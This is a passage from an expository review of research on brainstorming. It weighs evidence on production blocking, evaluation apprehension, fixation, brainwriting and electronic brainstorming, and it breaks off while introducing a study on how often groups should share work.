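The students without earphones are the most informative. Because members of these groups could not hear one another, they could not lose their thread by listening and had no reason to fear the others' opinions. Each expected the experimenters to assess their personal output, so they had as little reason to free ride as the students working alone. They still produced fewer than half as many ideas as those students did. Students who had the lights but ignored them did almost as well as students who worked alone without lights, so the lights themselves were not the problem.

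Diehl and Stroebe reported that waiting accounted for 96 per cent of the variance due to the experimental conditions. Whether people had to wait explained nearly all the difference between the five conditions' averages, but this figure leaves out differences between groups in the same condition. When those are included, the published test statistics imply that waiting accounted for about 78 per cent of the variance. That is still a very large effect, but the 96 per cent figure is not the share of the productivity loss that blocking explains.

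### How strong is the evidence?

The fourth experiment had only 15 groups, three to a condition, which was enough to detect a twofold difference but not a moderate one. The evidence that hearing other people made no difference is therefore much weaker than the evidence that waiting did. The averages of the three waiting conditions ranged from 38 to 56, so hearing others could have helped or hurt by an amount that so small an experiment would miss.

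The experimenters also told the students who had to wait that they were in a group condition, and the students who could speak freely that they were in an individual one. If people expect less of themselves in a group, some of the effect attributed to waiting may come from what the students were told. The promise of personal assessment should have limited this, but giving everyone the same description would have been cleaner.

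The light system may also have been stricter than conversation, where people overlap, interrupt and slip in a few words. The lights imposed silence until a second and a half after the last speaker had finished. That could explain why the groups round a table did somewhat better than the students with earphones, though the difference may be chance. Evaluation apprehension would predict the opposite, since people should feel more exposed face to face than in separate rooms.

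All four experiments took place in one laboratory, with pupils and students from one German town. In a master's thesis, *The Effects of Evaluation and Production Blocking*, Osten (1992) tested both explanations at Purdue University in the United States, using 171 students in 57 groups of three, or about 14 groups per condition. Groups with little production blocking produced significantly more ideas than groups with a lot of it, while outside evaluation had no significant harmful effect. The thesis is the better test of the two causes in one respect, because a failure to find an effect means more with so many groups.

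### Is there simply too little time to talk?

Groups that talk may produce fewer ideas simply because they have less time to say them. Four people in a 15-minute conversation share 15 minutes of speaking time, whereas working alone they would each have the full 15 minutes, or an hour in total.

Diehl and Stroebe did not think a lack of speaking time explained why groups that talk produce fewer ideas, and groups do seem to stop having ideas before their time is up. In the fourth experiment, talk of any kind filled only 73 per cent of the time available to the groups round the table, and the students who had to wait did not rate the time as any shorter than the others did. In the first experiment, talking groups had voiced more than 90 per cent of their ideas after 10 to 12 of their 15 minutes.

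Their figures don't fully answer the objection, though. The groups round the table produced about 56 ideas while talking for 73 per cent of the session. If they had talked without a pause at the same rate, they would have produced about 76, well short of the 106 from people working alone. To match the nominal groups, they would have had to fill the silences and also speak more briefly. So the shortage of speaking time limits how many ideas a group can produce, but these groups stayed well below that limit, and something else must explain why.

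Giving groups more time is not an obvious solution. Four people who meet for an hour use four hours of working time, while the same four people working apart for 15 minutes use one. Diehl and Stroebe argued that such a meeting would have to be more than four times as productive to make up for the extra time. Comparing the two would also be unfair to the people working apart, because group members can think while others talk.

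### Why waiting hurts

If groups have time to spare, it is not obvious why a short wait should halve the number of ideas people produce. Diehl and Stroebe had suggested that people forget what they were going to say, or drop it because someone else's remark makes it look weak. But the students without earphones lost as many ideas as the rest, although they heard no remarks that could distract them or make them reconsider.

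They then offered two other answers. One was that people can hold only a few ideas in mind at a time, so someone busy remembering one idea may be unable to develop another. If so, writing ideas down should help. Street found in 1974 that groups of three produced more ideas when members wrote down their own than when they dictated them to a member acting as recorder. But that comparison doesn't isolate memory, because members who write their own ideas also don't have to wait for the recorder.

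The other answer was that waiting reduces motivation by easing the pressure to keep thinking. Someone alone with a microphone has to fill the whole 15 minutes and is responsible for any silence, while a group member can relax when others talk and shares the blame for silences. This is close to free riding, although it doesn't require anyone to decide that the others can do the work. None of the four experiments tested this explanation, so it was a guess.

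In Diehl and Stroebe's 1991 sequel, subtitled "Tracking down the blocking effect", letting people take notes did not raise the number of ideas. Notes keep people from forgetting ideas they have already had, so the loss probably arises earlier, from ideas that never occur to them.

Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx (2003), in *Production blocking and idea generation*, tested this possibility in three experiments. Each participant worked alone at a computer, which imposed delays between having an idea and expressing it, as a conversation does. The researchers varied the length and predictability of these delays. Because no other members were present, differences between the conditions could not come from shyness or from leaving the work to someone else.

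Relatively long delays disrupted the way people organised their search for ideas. People who think without interruption tend to produce related ideas in runs. Someone considering what a library could lend may go from tools to toys to musical instruments. If she has to hold on to "toys" for half a minute before she can say it, she may lose her train of thought and have to start again somewhere else. She then never thinks of musical instruments, so a notepad could not have saved that idea.

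Unpredictable delays instead made people less flexible, which in this research usually means that their ideas covered fewer kinds of solution. A plausible reason is that people who don't know when their turn will come have to stay ready to speak, which leaves less attention for moving to a new part of the problem. Conversation has both difficulties, because other people's turns can be long and nobody knows when they will end.

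In 1972 Bouchard found that groups produced more ideas when members spoke in a fixed order and said "pass" if they had nothing to offer. Diehl and Stroebe put this down to less free riding, because everyone hears when a member passes. But members also knew roughly when they would speak, which may help explain the result. The round-robin stage of NGT works in the same way.

*How the group affects the mind* (2006) argues that turn taking interferes with both stages of having an idea, which are calling relevant knowledge to mind and making an idea from it. The 2003 experiments don't exclude the motivational explanation, which concerns how people behave when others share responsibility for the silence. But they show that delays harm thinking even when people work alone. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx also reported in 1999 that groups without time pressure made up for the loss by persisting longer.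 One would not expect this of people who were making little effort, although low effort is also easier to sustain.

### The dispute over the meta-analysis

Most researchers now treat blocking as the main cause. Rietzschel bases this view on the 1987, 1991 and 2003 studies, and Stroebe and Diehl took the same view in their 1994 review. But many of these researchers worked together, and the most complete early survey of other people's experiments reached a different conclusion.

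In their 1991 meta-analysis, Mullen, Johnson and Salas sorted the explanations into three types. Social psychological explanations concern the effects of other people's presence and attention, procedural ones concern how the task is run, including blocking, and economic ones concern effort and its rewards, including free riding. Mullen and colleagues judged the pattern of where the loss was largest to be highly consistent with the social psychological explanations, only marginally consistent with the procedural ones and highly inconsistent with the economic ones.

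They reason that an experimenter in the room and a tape recorder should make it harder to get away with doing little, so free riding predicts a smaller loss, but both went with a larger one. Being watched and recorded could well make people self-conscious, which would fit the larger loss. Blocking also can't explain why nominal groups lost some of their lead when their members sat together, since people who work in silence never wait for a turn.

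Stroebe and Diehl replied in the same journal that year with "You Can't Beat Good Experiments With Correlational Evidence". They objected that the experiments in which the experimenter stayed in the room may also have differed from the others in topic, participants or group size, and any of these could have produced the larger loss. Diehl and Stroebe's own experiments had changed one thing at a time and assigned people to conditions at random.

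Using the meta-analysis as evidence against blocking has another problem. Members of a talking group nearly always have to take turns, so blocking was present in almost every experiment. A cause that hardly varies can't explain why the loss was larger in one experiment than in another, even if it produces most of the loss in all of them. The meta-analysis could detect blocking only indirectly, by comparing speech with writing or by comparing groups of different sizes, and the other explanations also predict an effect of group size.

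The third Tübingen experiment also conflicts with the meta-analysis on how observers affect the gap between people working alone and groups that talk. In the experiment, judges and a camera narrowed the gap because people working alone lost more ideas than groups did. Among people who expected personal assessment, it fell from 49.5 ideas to 26. An experimenter sitting in the room is not the same as a judge behind a mirror, and neither result is strong enough to override the other. Diehl and Stroebe found that observers can sharply reduce what one person produces, but their effect on the gap is unclear.

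The experiments deserve more weight on the main question. Making people wait reproduced the whole loss by itself, and no one has shown that fear of judgement can do the same in a group that follows Osborn's rules. But most of this evidence comes from students of equal standing who were told not to criticise. Some people are more easily inhibited than others, and Camacho and Paulus linked social anxiety to poorer brainstorming in 1995. In a staff meeting, where a manager hears every suggestion and will remember the foolish ones, members may feel more like the students who expected judges. Evaluation apprehension could then reduce the number of ideas far more than it did in most laboratory groups.

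### Matching each other's output

Paulus and Dzindolet proposed another social cause in 1993. People who are unsure how many ideas are enough look at what the others are doing, so the members of a talking group come to match each other. Because blocking keeps everyone's output low in the first few minutes, they match each other at a low level. Members may then settle for a pace well below what they could manage and see nothing wrong with it.

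Matching complements blocking as an explanation because it prolongs blocking's effect. It would help explain why groups leave a quarter of their time unused, since a member who has offered as many ideas as anyone else has no obvious reason to search for more. It also fits the satisfaction people report after group sessions, because each member sees only the rest of the group and compares well with them.

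The experiment with the lights can't separate the two causes. Students without earphones couldn't hear how many ideas the others had, but they could see from the lights how often the others spoke. Those who had to wait saw only one person's light on at a time, while those who could ignore the lights saw everyone talking freely. Some of the difference between them may therefore come from the pace each set of students thought was normal.

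## Does hearing other people's ideas help or hinder?

Osborn argued that groups help because one person's idea sparks another's. The experiments on waiting leave this open, because a group that takes turns loses so many ideas that any benefit from listening would be hard to see. A better test has people work alone, free to write at any moment, while they read or listen to other people's ideas.

### How one idea leads to another

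Nijstad and Stroebe's *How the group affects the mind* presents a model called search for ideas in associative memory. In this model, people generate ideas by repeatedly searching their long-term memory in two stages. First, a cue, such as the problem itself or an idea that has just come up, calls to mind a cluster of related knowledge. The person then turns that knowledge into ideas, which tend to come in a run because they draw on the same cluster. Eventually the cluster yields nothing new and the person needs another cue. Failed attempts to find an idea also affect how long people keep going.

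According to the model, other people can help with the first stage. A remark can give the listener a cue they would not have found alone, or would have found only after several failures. But the same remark may interrupt the listener halfway through a run of ideas.

Suppose a town wants less traffic in its centre, and two residents, Hannah and Piet, discuss what to do. Hannah takes the bus to work and Piet drives a delivery van.

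| What Hannah is thinking about | What Piet says | What she does next |
|---|---|---|
| Buses. She has suggested more buses and cheaper fares, and can't think of anything else. | Deliver to shops at night. | She starts thinking about when people travel, and suggests staggered school hours and later office starts. |
| When people travel. She is about to suggest moving market day. | Charge more for parking. | She turns to prices and suggests a toll on the main road. She never comes back to market day. |

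Piet's first remark opened a cluster that Hannah had not touched, and his second cut a run of ideas short. Piet would probably have thought of night deliveries and parking charges on his own, so those don't count in the conversation's favour. The conversation helped if it prompted more ideas that neither would have had alone, such as staggered school hours, than it made them lose, such as moving market day. If Piet joins in on school hours, they are both searching the same cluster, whereas apart they might have searched two.

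Theory alone doesn't establish which effect is larger. According to *Making Group Brainstorming More Effective* (2002), computer simulations of an associative memory model suggest that groups could produce ideas that people alone are less likely to have. But this result follows from the model's assumption that one idea can call up another, which means extra cues are bound to help sometimes. *The role of individual memory and attention processes during electronic brainstorming* uses a different model of memory and predicts that input from others reduces the number of ideas a person has.

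### What people gain from other people's ideas

Dugosh, Paulus, Roland and Yang published three experiments on this question in 2000. In two, people brainstormed while listening to ideas on tape, and in the third they exchanged ideas by computer. Hearing or reading ideas increased the number people produced, during the exposure and afterwards. How much it helped depended on how many ideas people were exposed to, whether irrelevant material came with them, and how people directed their attention.

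Leggett Dugosh and Paulus (2005), in *Cognitive and social comparison processes in brainstorming*, showed 160 people either many ideas or few, and either common ideas or unusual ones. People came up with more new ideas when they saw many ideas rather than few, and when they saw common ideas rather than unusual ones. Under the associative model, common ideas probably helped more because they connect to more of what people already know.

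In *Stimulation of individual creativity in electronic brainstorming*, 144 students saw common, rare or absurd ideas and took a test that asks for alternative uses of familiar objects. The rare ideas made their answers more original. This is compatible with the earlier result, which concerns the number of ideas rather than their originality.

The clearest evidence on variety comes from an experiment by Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx, reported in *Cognitive stimulation and interference in groups* (Nijstad, 2002). Participants saw ideas from either a wide range of categories or only a few, grouped by category or in random order. Compared with people who saw no ideas, those who saw a wide range came up with more diverse ideas, and those who saw many ideas from a few categories came up with more ideas in each category. Rietzschel adds that participants produced the same total number of ideas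 whether the ideas they saw were varied or similar.

Seeing ideas helped overall because people moved on to a new category faster. This fits the model well, since people working alone are most likely to get stuck when looking for a new cue. Participants also produced their own ideas in a more orderly sequence when the examples were grouped by category. Ideas are rarely grouped this way in conversation, because each speaker is following a different line of thought.

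People can also work directly on an idea instead of using it as a cue. Rietzschel and Nijstad (2020), in *Group Creativity*, cite a 2011 study by Kohn, Paulus and Choi in which groups that actively built on earlier ideas outperformed groups that didn't. More motivated groups may also be more likely to build on ideas, so building may not explain the whole difference. Kohn, Paulus and Choi also asked people to combine ideas they were given. The Psychologist reported that when those ideas were rare, people working together produced combinations that judges rated as more novel and more feasible than those of people working alone. When the ideas were common, the groups' combinations scored higher for impact. Conversation may therefore be better suited to combining ideas than to listing them.

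### Breadth and depth

Covering fewer categories may sometimes help. The first answers that come to mind are usually the ones everybody gives. Asked for uses of a brick, for example, people start with building something. Someone who stays on one part of a problem after the obvious answers run out may reach more original ones. Rietzschel tested this in three experiments that asked people for ways to improve or maintain their health.

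In the first, 93 students wrote down ideas for ten minutes. Beforehand, some answered four questions about their own eating habits, others answered questions about hygiene, sport or politics, and the rest answered none. Students who answered the eating questions devoted 32 per cent of their ideas to nutrition, compared with 18 to 22 per cent for those who answered questions about politics or no questions. The first group's nutrition ideas were slightly more original, scoring 1.44 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.19 and 1.28 for the other two.

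In the second experiment, 94 students also saw other people's ideas. Each time a student entered an idea, a new one from an earlier session appeared above the text box.

| Questions beforehand and ideas on screen | Share of ideas about nutrition | Originality of those ideas |
|---|---|---|
| both about nutrition | 69% | 2.10 |
| one about nutrition, the other about hygiene | 32% | 1.64 |
| neither questions nor ideas | 16% | 1.28 |

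Going deeper into nutrition made the nutrition ideas more original, although 2.10 is still a low score. The effect on hygiene ideas was weaker and only marginally significant. Neither the questions nor the ideas on screen significantly changed the total number of ideas or their average originality. The students had only ten minutes, so focusing on nutrition presumably left them less time for other topics.

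Rietzschel then put the students in pairs, expecting conversation to strengthen the effect, because if both partners had just been thinking about food, each one's remarks should keep the other on the subject. Seventy-four pairs either talked or worked in separate rooms for 20 minutes. The questions had the same effect whether or not the partners talked. Talking pairs averaged 28 ideas and separated pairs 52, but the average originality of their ideas was about equal.

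Any stimulation the partners gave each other did not come close to making up for what they lost by talking. The result also weakens the advice that people who want to talk from the start should do so in pairs. Most earlier experiments with pairs had found no difference, but these pairs lost nearly half their ideas.

A leader can also get depth without any exchange of ideas by dividing the problem into parts. Rietzschel describes a 1996 experiment by Dennis, Valacich, Connolly and Wynne in which people produced more ideas, and more good ones, when they worked on one part at a time. Coskun and colleagues found in 2000 that dividing the problem raised output in both talking and nominal groups. Each part acts as a new cue, as a colleague's remark would, but comes at a predictable time.

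### Getting stuck on other people's ideas

Talking groups tend to produce a narrower range of ideas than nominal groups. In 1999 Larey and Paulus sorted the ideas of both kinds of group into categories and found that the talking groups stayed within fewer of them. In their 2018 review, *Enhancing Collaborative Ideation in Organizations*, Paulus, Baruah and Kenworthy attribute this partly to an unspoken pressure to agree, which can lead members to settle quickly on a limited range of superficial ideas. But pressure to agree can't be the whole explanation, because the same narrowing occurs when people work at computers and read ideas from someone they never meet.

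At Texas A&M University, Nicholas Kohn and Steven Smith demonstrated fixation, their term for getting stuck on the ideas one has seen (*Collaborative fixation*, 2010). In their three experiments, students spent twenty minutes at a computer listing ways to improve the university (Fradera, *Stuck on your ideas*, 2011).

In the first experiment, half the students could read the ideas of three other group members in a chat window, and half worked alone. The students who worked alone, pooled into nominal groups, produced more ideas and covered more categories. Everyone could type at any time, so waiting for a turn can't explain the difference, although reading the chat took time.

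In the second experiment, each student had one partner, who was secretly working for the experimenters. The partner sent between one and twenty typical ideas from the most common categories, such as transport and food. When students received many of these, their own ideas were less novel, covered fewer categories, and rarely came from the uncommon ones. They still had about as many ideas, so they had more within each category. This matches what Nijstad found when people saw many ideas from only a few categories.

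Smith argues in *The Constraining Effects of Initial Ideas* that people can't simply ignore ideas they have seen, because those ideas come back to mind involuntarily. Each time a person recalls something, it becomes easier to recall again, and the alternatives become relatively harder to recall. Smith describes experiments in which people invented creatures for a planet like Earth. Half of them first saw three examples, all with four legs, two antennae and a tail. They produced as many creatures as the others but were far more likely to include those features, even when the experimenters asked for creatures as different from the examples as possible.

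Smith and David Jansson found the same with engineering students who had to design a spill-proof coffee cup. The sample cup had a straw and a mouthpiece that leaked. The experimenters pointed out these faults and told the students not to use either feature, but the students' designs still included them. Professional engineers showed the same effect in another experiment.

Examples may also do more harm to the best ideas than to the average ones. PsyPost's *Cognitive fixation from Google searches hurts a teams ability to innovate* describes a dataset by Oliva and Storm in which 19 of the 20 ideas given the top mark for creativity came from people who had not used Google. Twenty ideas is a small sample, but the result matters more to someone who needs one excellent idea than to someone who needs a long list.

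### Remembering together

People interfere with each other in a similar way when they try to remember things together. A group recalls less than the combined lists of the same number of people working alone. In 1997 Basden, Basden, Bryner and Thomas reported four experiments in which people recalled lists of words that fell into categories. Recalling together ordinarily disrupted memory in all four, according to Memory Key's summary of the paper, *Does collaboration disrupt retrieval strategies?*

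Their explanation is that each person works through the list in their own order. One may go through the animals and then the tools, while another starts with the furniture. When somebody else says "chair", people tend to drop their own order and follow, and may not go back to the animals they had left. The groups in these experiments took turns speaking, but this did not prevent the disruption.

Cues can hinder recall even without a second person. Smith cites a 1973 experiment by Rundus in which giving people some of the words they had memorised, just as they began to recall the list, made the rest harder to remember, though most people would expect the words to help.

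The recall experiments show that other people's contributions disrupt a person's search of memory, but they probably understate what a varied group can gain from sharing ideas. Everyone in a recall experiment has studied the same list, so nobody can contribute a word that is new to the others. Members of a real team know different things, and a colleague's idea can bring in knowledge that the listener didn't have.

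### What separates help from harm

Four conditions seem to decide whether hearing other people's ideas does more good than harm. The evidence is strongest for not having to wait for a turn. Rietzschel and Nijstad report that the productivity loss disappears when people can exchange ideas in writing or by computer without taking turns, and that such groups sometimes produce ideas that members probably would not have had alone. But Kohn and Smith's chat groups did worse than nominal groups even though nobody had to wait.

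People also have to pay attention to others' ideas to benefit from them. Paulus and colleagues point out that someone exchanging ideas by computer can ignore everyone else's and gain nothing. But attention takes time away from a person's own search, and it doesn't prevent copying, since the students who used the forbidden straw had noticed it. The associative model suggests reading others' ideas when one's own have run out, not in the middle of a run. People can do this with a written list but not in a conversation.

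Seeing a variety of ideas helps because it leads people to search more widely. The ideas that Kohn and Smith planted all came from common categories, which is probably why they narrowed the students' thinking so reliably. Groups of similar people may narrow their own thinking in much the same way. Rietzschel noticed that psychology students discussing improvements to their own course all had more or less the same complaints, and their ideas were not very original. *Making Group Brainstorming More Effective* therefore recommends mixed groups.

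The last condition is time alone afterwards. In Kohn and Smith's third experiment, some students were shown typical ideas during the first half of the session, and some took a five-minute break on an unrelated task before the second half. Among students who had seen the planted ideas, those who took the break had 86 per cent more ideas in the second half and covered 57 per cent more categories than those who carried on without one. Students who had seen no planted ideas gained nothing from the break, which suggests that it works by weakening the influence of other people's ideas, not by resting the mind.

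Kohn's dissertation, *An examination of fixation in brainstorming*, calls the findings on breaks mixed. In *Alternating Incubation Effects in the Generation of Category Exemplars*, Smith, Gerkens and Angello found that people listed more items, and more novel ones, when they alternated between two categories, but only in some of their experiments. Switching did not help when the categories were birds and clothing.

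Time alone can also come in the middle of a discussion. Rotterdam School of Management (2014) described research in which groups paused for five minutes so members could think silently about the problem. The pause helped, especially in groups with at least one introverted member.

NGT meets most of these conditions. Members write their first ideas in silence, so they don't fixate on other people's, and the chart then gives them a varied list to read. Most versions lack a second period of silence, so members have to come up with new ideas while listening, when their attention is most divided. A leader could add five minutes of silent writing once the chart is full, which would take up little of an hour-long meeting. The evidence for doing so is indirect, since it comes from experiments with tapes, chat windows and planted ideas.

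## Can a group share ideas without losing output?

The experiment with the lights suggested that waiting to speak causes most of the loss in a talking group. If so, a group whose members can all contribute at once should produce as many ideas as the same number of people working apart, and it might produce more if members can also read each other's ideas. Groups can work this way on paper or on computers.

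Nominal groups usually produce about twice as many ideas as talking groups, so a format has to beat a nominal group to show that members gain something from each other.

### Passing ideas on paper

In 1974, Street found that groups of three had more ideas when members wrote their own than when they dictated them, an early hint that writing helps. Researchers now call the written exchange of ideas brainwriting. *Group Ideation with Brainwriting* (2022) describes Method 6-3-5, a version designers often use. Six people each write three ideas in the top row of a form, pass the form on after five minutes, and add three more to the form they receive. After half an hour, the six forms hold up to 108 ideas, with no need for a note-taker.

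Reaching that total takes six people half an hour, or 180 minutes of working time, so even full forms amount to only 0.6 ideas a minute. In the experiment with the lights, students working alone produced about 1.8 different ideas per minute of working time, and those talking around a table produced 0.9. These rates are not strictly comparable, because a design solution takes longer to write down than a short suggestion about unemployment. Still, a quota of three ideas per round limits people who produce ideas quickly, even if it encourages those who would otherwise write little.

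Paulus and Yang tested a looser version in 2000. Members of four-person groups wrote ideas on slips of paper and passed them around. Once everyone had read a slip, it went in the middle of the table. Each member used a different colour of pen so the researchers could see who had written what, which should have discouraged free riding.

These groups produced more ideas than nominal groups. In a second session everyone worked alone, and those who had shared slips had an even larger lead. Since they were no longer in a group, this lead probably came from the ideas they had read, as the associative memory model would predict.

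This is one of the clearer cases of a group producing more than the same people would have apart, but the advantage may not be robust. Goldenberg, Larson and Wiley (2013), in *Goal instructions, response format, and idea generation in groups*, tested whether it came from groups and individuals recording their answers differently. For example, if group members fill separate slips while people working alone write one long list, the format might explain part of the difference. Later researchers cite their experiment as evidence that group writing does not always beat writing alone.

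*There's a Better Way to Brainstorm*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a small study in which Paulus and colleagues asked 57 employees of a technology company what makes an excellent team. Some wrote alone for ten minutes and then began passing slips of paper round, while others did the two stages in reverse. Those who started as a group had 37 per cent more ideas than those who started alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result is still encouraging because the writing groups did no worse than people writing alone, whereas talking groups usually do worse.

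In their 2018 review, Paulus and colleagues also mention a workshop in which writing yielded twice as many ideas as talking. Nominal groups outproduce talking groups by about the same ratio, so this shows only that writing avoids the loss of output that comes with talking.

They describe several ways of sharing slips, which nobody had compared at the time. Members can pass slips around, add an idea to a slip they receive, or put slips in a pile for others to read when they like. Passing ensures that people read each other's ideas, but it may interrupt them. A pile lets them wait until they are stuck, though they may never look at it.

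No one had tested how large a writing group should be. If everyone reads everything, each member of a group of four reads three slips for every one they write. In a group of ten they read nine, so larger groups would have less time to write.

People's preferences are also an obstacle to the method. Paulus and colleagues find that participants feel somewhat awkward writing at first and that most would probably rather talk. The Psychologist notes that extraverts who are used to brainstorming may find the silence uncomfortable. It also reports that the management researcher Peter Heslin called in 2009 for rigorous field tests.

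### Typing into a shared list

In electronic brainstorming, each member types ideas at a computer and the software adds them to a list that everyone can read, often without names. Nobody has to wait for a turn, and anonymity should reduce the fear of being judged.

In 1991 Gallupe and colleagues found that four-person groups who typed produced more ideas than groups who talked, and about as many as people who typed alone. Typing seemed to remove the loss without adding a gain. *Electronic Brainstorming And Group Size* (Gallupe, Dennis and colleagues, 1992) then compared typing and talking in groups of two, four and six at Queen's University in Canada, and in groups of six and twelve at the University of Arizona. The typing groups' lead over the talking groups grew with group size. But talking groups do worse as they grow, so this result doesn't show that typing groups did better than people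 working apart.

Dennis and Valacich made that comparison in 1993 and found that electronic groups of twelve produced more ideas than nominal groups of twelve, while groups of six showed no reliable difference. *Idea Generation in Computer-Based Groups* (1994) reports three more experiments in which large electronic groups beat nominal groups of the same size. A 2007 meta-analysis by DeRosa, Smith and Hantula found that nominal groups did better when groups were small and electronic groups did better when they were large.

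According to a fourth experiment in the 1994 paper, removing production blocking accounted for a significant part of the electronic groups' advantage. Members of a nominal group don't have to wait their turn either, so removing blocking can bring a group up to the nominal level, but any further gain must have another cause.

One possible explanation is that people working apart waste effort on ideas someone else has already listed, and waste more as the group grows. Suppose a problem has 100 possible ideas, and each person working alone has a one in ten chance of thinking of each. On average, each person then lists ten ideas, and *n* people together list 100 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) different ones.

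| People working apart | Entries on all lists | Different ideas | Share of entries that are repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 19 | 5% |
| 4 | 40 | 34 | 14% |
| 8 | 80 | 57 | 29% |
| 12 | 120 | 72 | 40% |

Real groups would repeat themselves more than this, since some ideas are much more obvious than others. Members who can see a shared list can skip the ideas already on it and look for new ones. In a group of four, this prevents only about six repeats, which may not justify the time spent reading. In a group of twelve, it could prevent 48.

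Avoiding repeats can at best keep each person as productive as they would be alone. *Computer mediated idea generation* (1993) suggests that people sometimes do better than that because they prompt each other. It compared groups of five and ten working by computer, in which members had either all the same information or different pieces of it. Groups of ten produced more than groups of five. As groups grew, the average contribution per person fell when everyone had the same information but rose when members had different information. A bigger group therefore seems to help most if the extra people know something new.

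### The dispute over electronic brainstorming

Alain Pinsonneault and colleagues challenged the enthusiasm for the technology in their 1999 paper *Electronic Brainstorming: The Illusion of Productivity*. They compared four methods in an experiment: working alone, talking, typing anonymously and typing under one's name. They tested newly formed and established groups on sensitive and less sensitive topics, and expected some of these conditions to favour typing, for example by making anonymity more valuable.

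Nominal groups produced significantly more ideas overall than groups using any of the other methods. They did at least as well as the electronic groups even in the conditions that should have most favored electronic brainstorming. Pinsonneault and colleagues suggested that the illusion of group productivity also misleads researchers when they ask participants how well a group did instead of counting its ideas.

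Dennis and Valacich replied the same year in *Research Note. Electronic Brainstorming*. They agreed that any benefit for small groups is an illusion and that such groups might be better off working apart, but argued that for large groups typing has clear advantages over both talking and working alone. Pinsonneault and colleagues answered in *Research Note. The Illusion of Electronic Brainstorming Productivity* that the evidence was not strong enough to establish this, even for groups of nine or more.

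Members of the two camps later ran an experiment together, reported in *Patterns in Electronic Brainstorming* (Dennis, Pinsonneault and colleagues, 2008). They varied group size and how much members could gain from each other's ideas, and found no sign that people slacked off in larger groups. Nominal groups produced more ideas than electronic groups in the first part of the session and fewer in the last part. Dennis and colleagues concluded that other people's ideas matter only in longer sessions, and recommended at least 30 minutes for electronic brainstorming. In the 2012 experiment, talking groups also caught up with nominal groups in the second ten minutes.

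At the start, reading the group's shared ideas only takes time away from writing down one's own. It becomes useful once people run out of their own ideas, but the usual short laboratory session may end before then.

Size and time may still not be enough in practice. In *Individual and group electronic brainstorming in an industrial setting* (Dornburg, Hendrickson and Davidson, 2008), fairly large groups of employees worked on difficult problems that mattered to their organisation. People who worked individually produced at least as many ideas as the groups, and better ones. By contrast, *Group, Sub-Group, and Nominal Group Idea Generation* reports two computer-based studies in which whole groups produced more and better ideas than smaller subgroups or people working separately.

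The two sides agree about small teams, which include most groups that use NGT. Seven people typing into a shared document should do much better than seven people talking, but there is little reason to expect more ideas from them than from seven people writing separate lists. For a dozen or more people, the evidence on balance favours a shared list over separate ones, though this advantage is less dependable than that of nominal groups over talking groups.

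### Talking by video

Video calls don't remove blocking, and Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav found evidence in 2022 that they may make the loss a little worse. In their experiment, 602 people worked in pairs for five minutes on new uses for a product, either in the same room or by video from separate rooms. Pairs in the same room averaged 16.8 ideas and pairs on video 14.7, about 12 per cent fewer. Video had the same disadvantage among nearly 1,500 engineers in five countries who developed product ideas for their own company.

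Brucks and Levav tracked where people looked. Those on video spent more time looking at their partner and less time looking round the room, and people who looked round more tended to have more ideas. Brucks and Levav argue that concentrating on a screen also narrows what people think about.

Neither experiment included people working alone, so the results don't show how much output pairs lose by talking over video instead of working separately. The extra loss from video is small compared with the gap between talking groups and nominal groups of four. A team that meets by video would probably gain more by typing ideas into a shared document during the call than by travelling to talk in person.

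### Alone first or together first

A group can also divide the session so that people spend part of it alone. If they start alone, they can list ideas without their colleagues' influence, and they have something to say as soon as the group meets. If they start together, they can follow up on what they heard afterwards. Paulus and Yang's second session suggests that this later solo period can be especially productive.

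Groups that talk seem to produce fewer ideas than people working alone, even when they spend part of the session apart. In 1969 Rotter and Portugal compared people who worked alone throughout, people who talked throughout, and groups that did one and then the other, in either order. Both mixed orders produced more ideas than talking throughout and fewer than working alone throughout. Baruah and Paulus later found that starting alone was more productive than starting together.

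Ahn, van Swol and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced Motivation and Decision Making from Going Hybrid*, tried to improve the mixed format by adding a trained facilitator. They asked 150 students to design the best backpack for people like themselves. Thirty-six groups of three wrote alone for 6 minutes and then talked for 12, led by the facilitator. The other students wrote alone for all 18 minutes, and the researchers pooled them into 14 nominal groups.

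Students who wrote alone throughout averaged 22.9 ideas each, and members of the mixed groups averaged 16.9. The loss must have come almost entirely from the 12 minutes of talk, because both sets of students spent the first 6 minutes writing alone. If the students who wrote alone throughout worked at a steady pace, they had about 7.6 ideas in the first 6 minutes and 15.3 in the rest. Members of the mixed groups would then have had about 9.3 each while talking, or about 40 per cent fewer. If ideas came faster at the start, as they usually do, the percentage loss during the talk was greater.

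Members of the mixed groups did report clearer goals, more energy, more absorption and a more attractive task, by about 0.4 to 0.7 of a point on seven-point scales. Some of this may reflect the wording of the questions. Group members rated statements such as "my group was full of energy", while people working alone rated their own energy, and it is easier to rate a group generously than oneself.

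Alternation looks better when the group stages are silent. Korde (2014), in *Hyrbid Brainwriting*, ran three experiments in which people switched between writing alone and exchanging written ideas. In the first, starting alone produced slightly more ideas than starting as a group. Korde compared the version that started alone with the two unmixed methods:

| Experiment | Against writing alone throughout | Against group writing throughout |
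|---|---|---|
| 1 | alternating groups ahead | not compared |
| 2 | no significant difference | alternating groups ahead |
| 3 | no significant difference | alternating groups ahead |

All participants had practice sessions in the second experiment, but none did in the first. Practice may have helped people working alone to catch up, although the experiments also differed in other ways. Korde and Paulus published three alternation experiments in 2017, probably these. In *Alternate Solo & Team*, a blog post for people who run brainstorming sessions, Utley takes them as evidence that alternating is the key to a productive session. The results support alternating over constant sharing, but alternating beat constant solitary work in only one of the three experiments.

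In a second study at the technology company, some employees wrote alone for 8 minutes at a time, with 3-minute breaks to read what their colleagues had written, while others wrote and passed slips continuously. The alternating groups produced ideas at a 71 per cent higher rate per person while writing. If the reading breaks are counted, the advantage would be about 24 per cent. No group in the study wrote alone throughout.

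Separating reading from writing probably helps because people can finish a run of ideas before they look at anyone else's. This strengthens the case for adding a second period of silent writing to NGT. Before that period, members could pass their sheets round in silence instead of reading their ideas out.

### How often to share

Alternation also raises the question of how often people should see each other's work. Ethan Bernstein, Jesse Shore and David Lazer tested this in 2018 on a problem that has a best answer, finding the shortest route that visits every point on a map and returns to the start. People worked on it in groups of three over many rounds. Some could always see the others' latest routes, some never could, and some saw them only at intervals.

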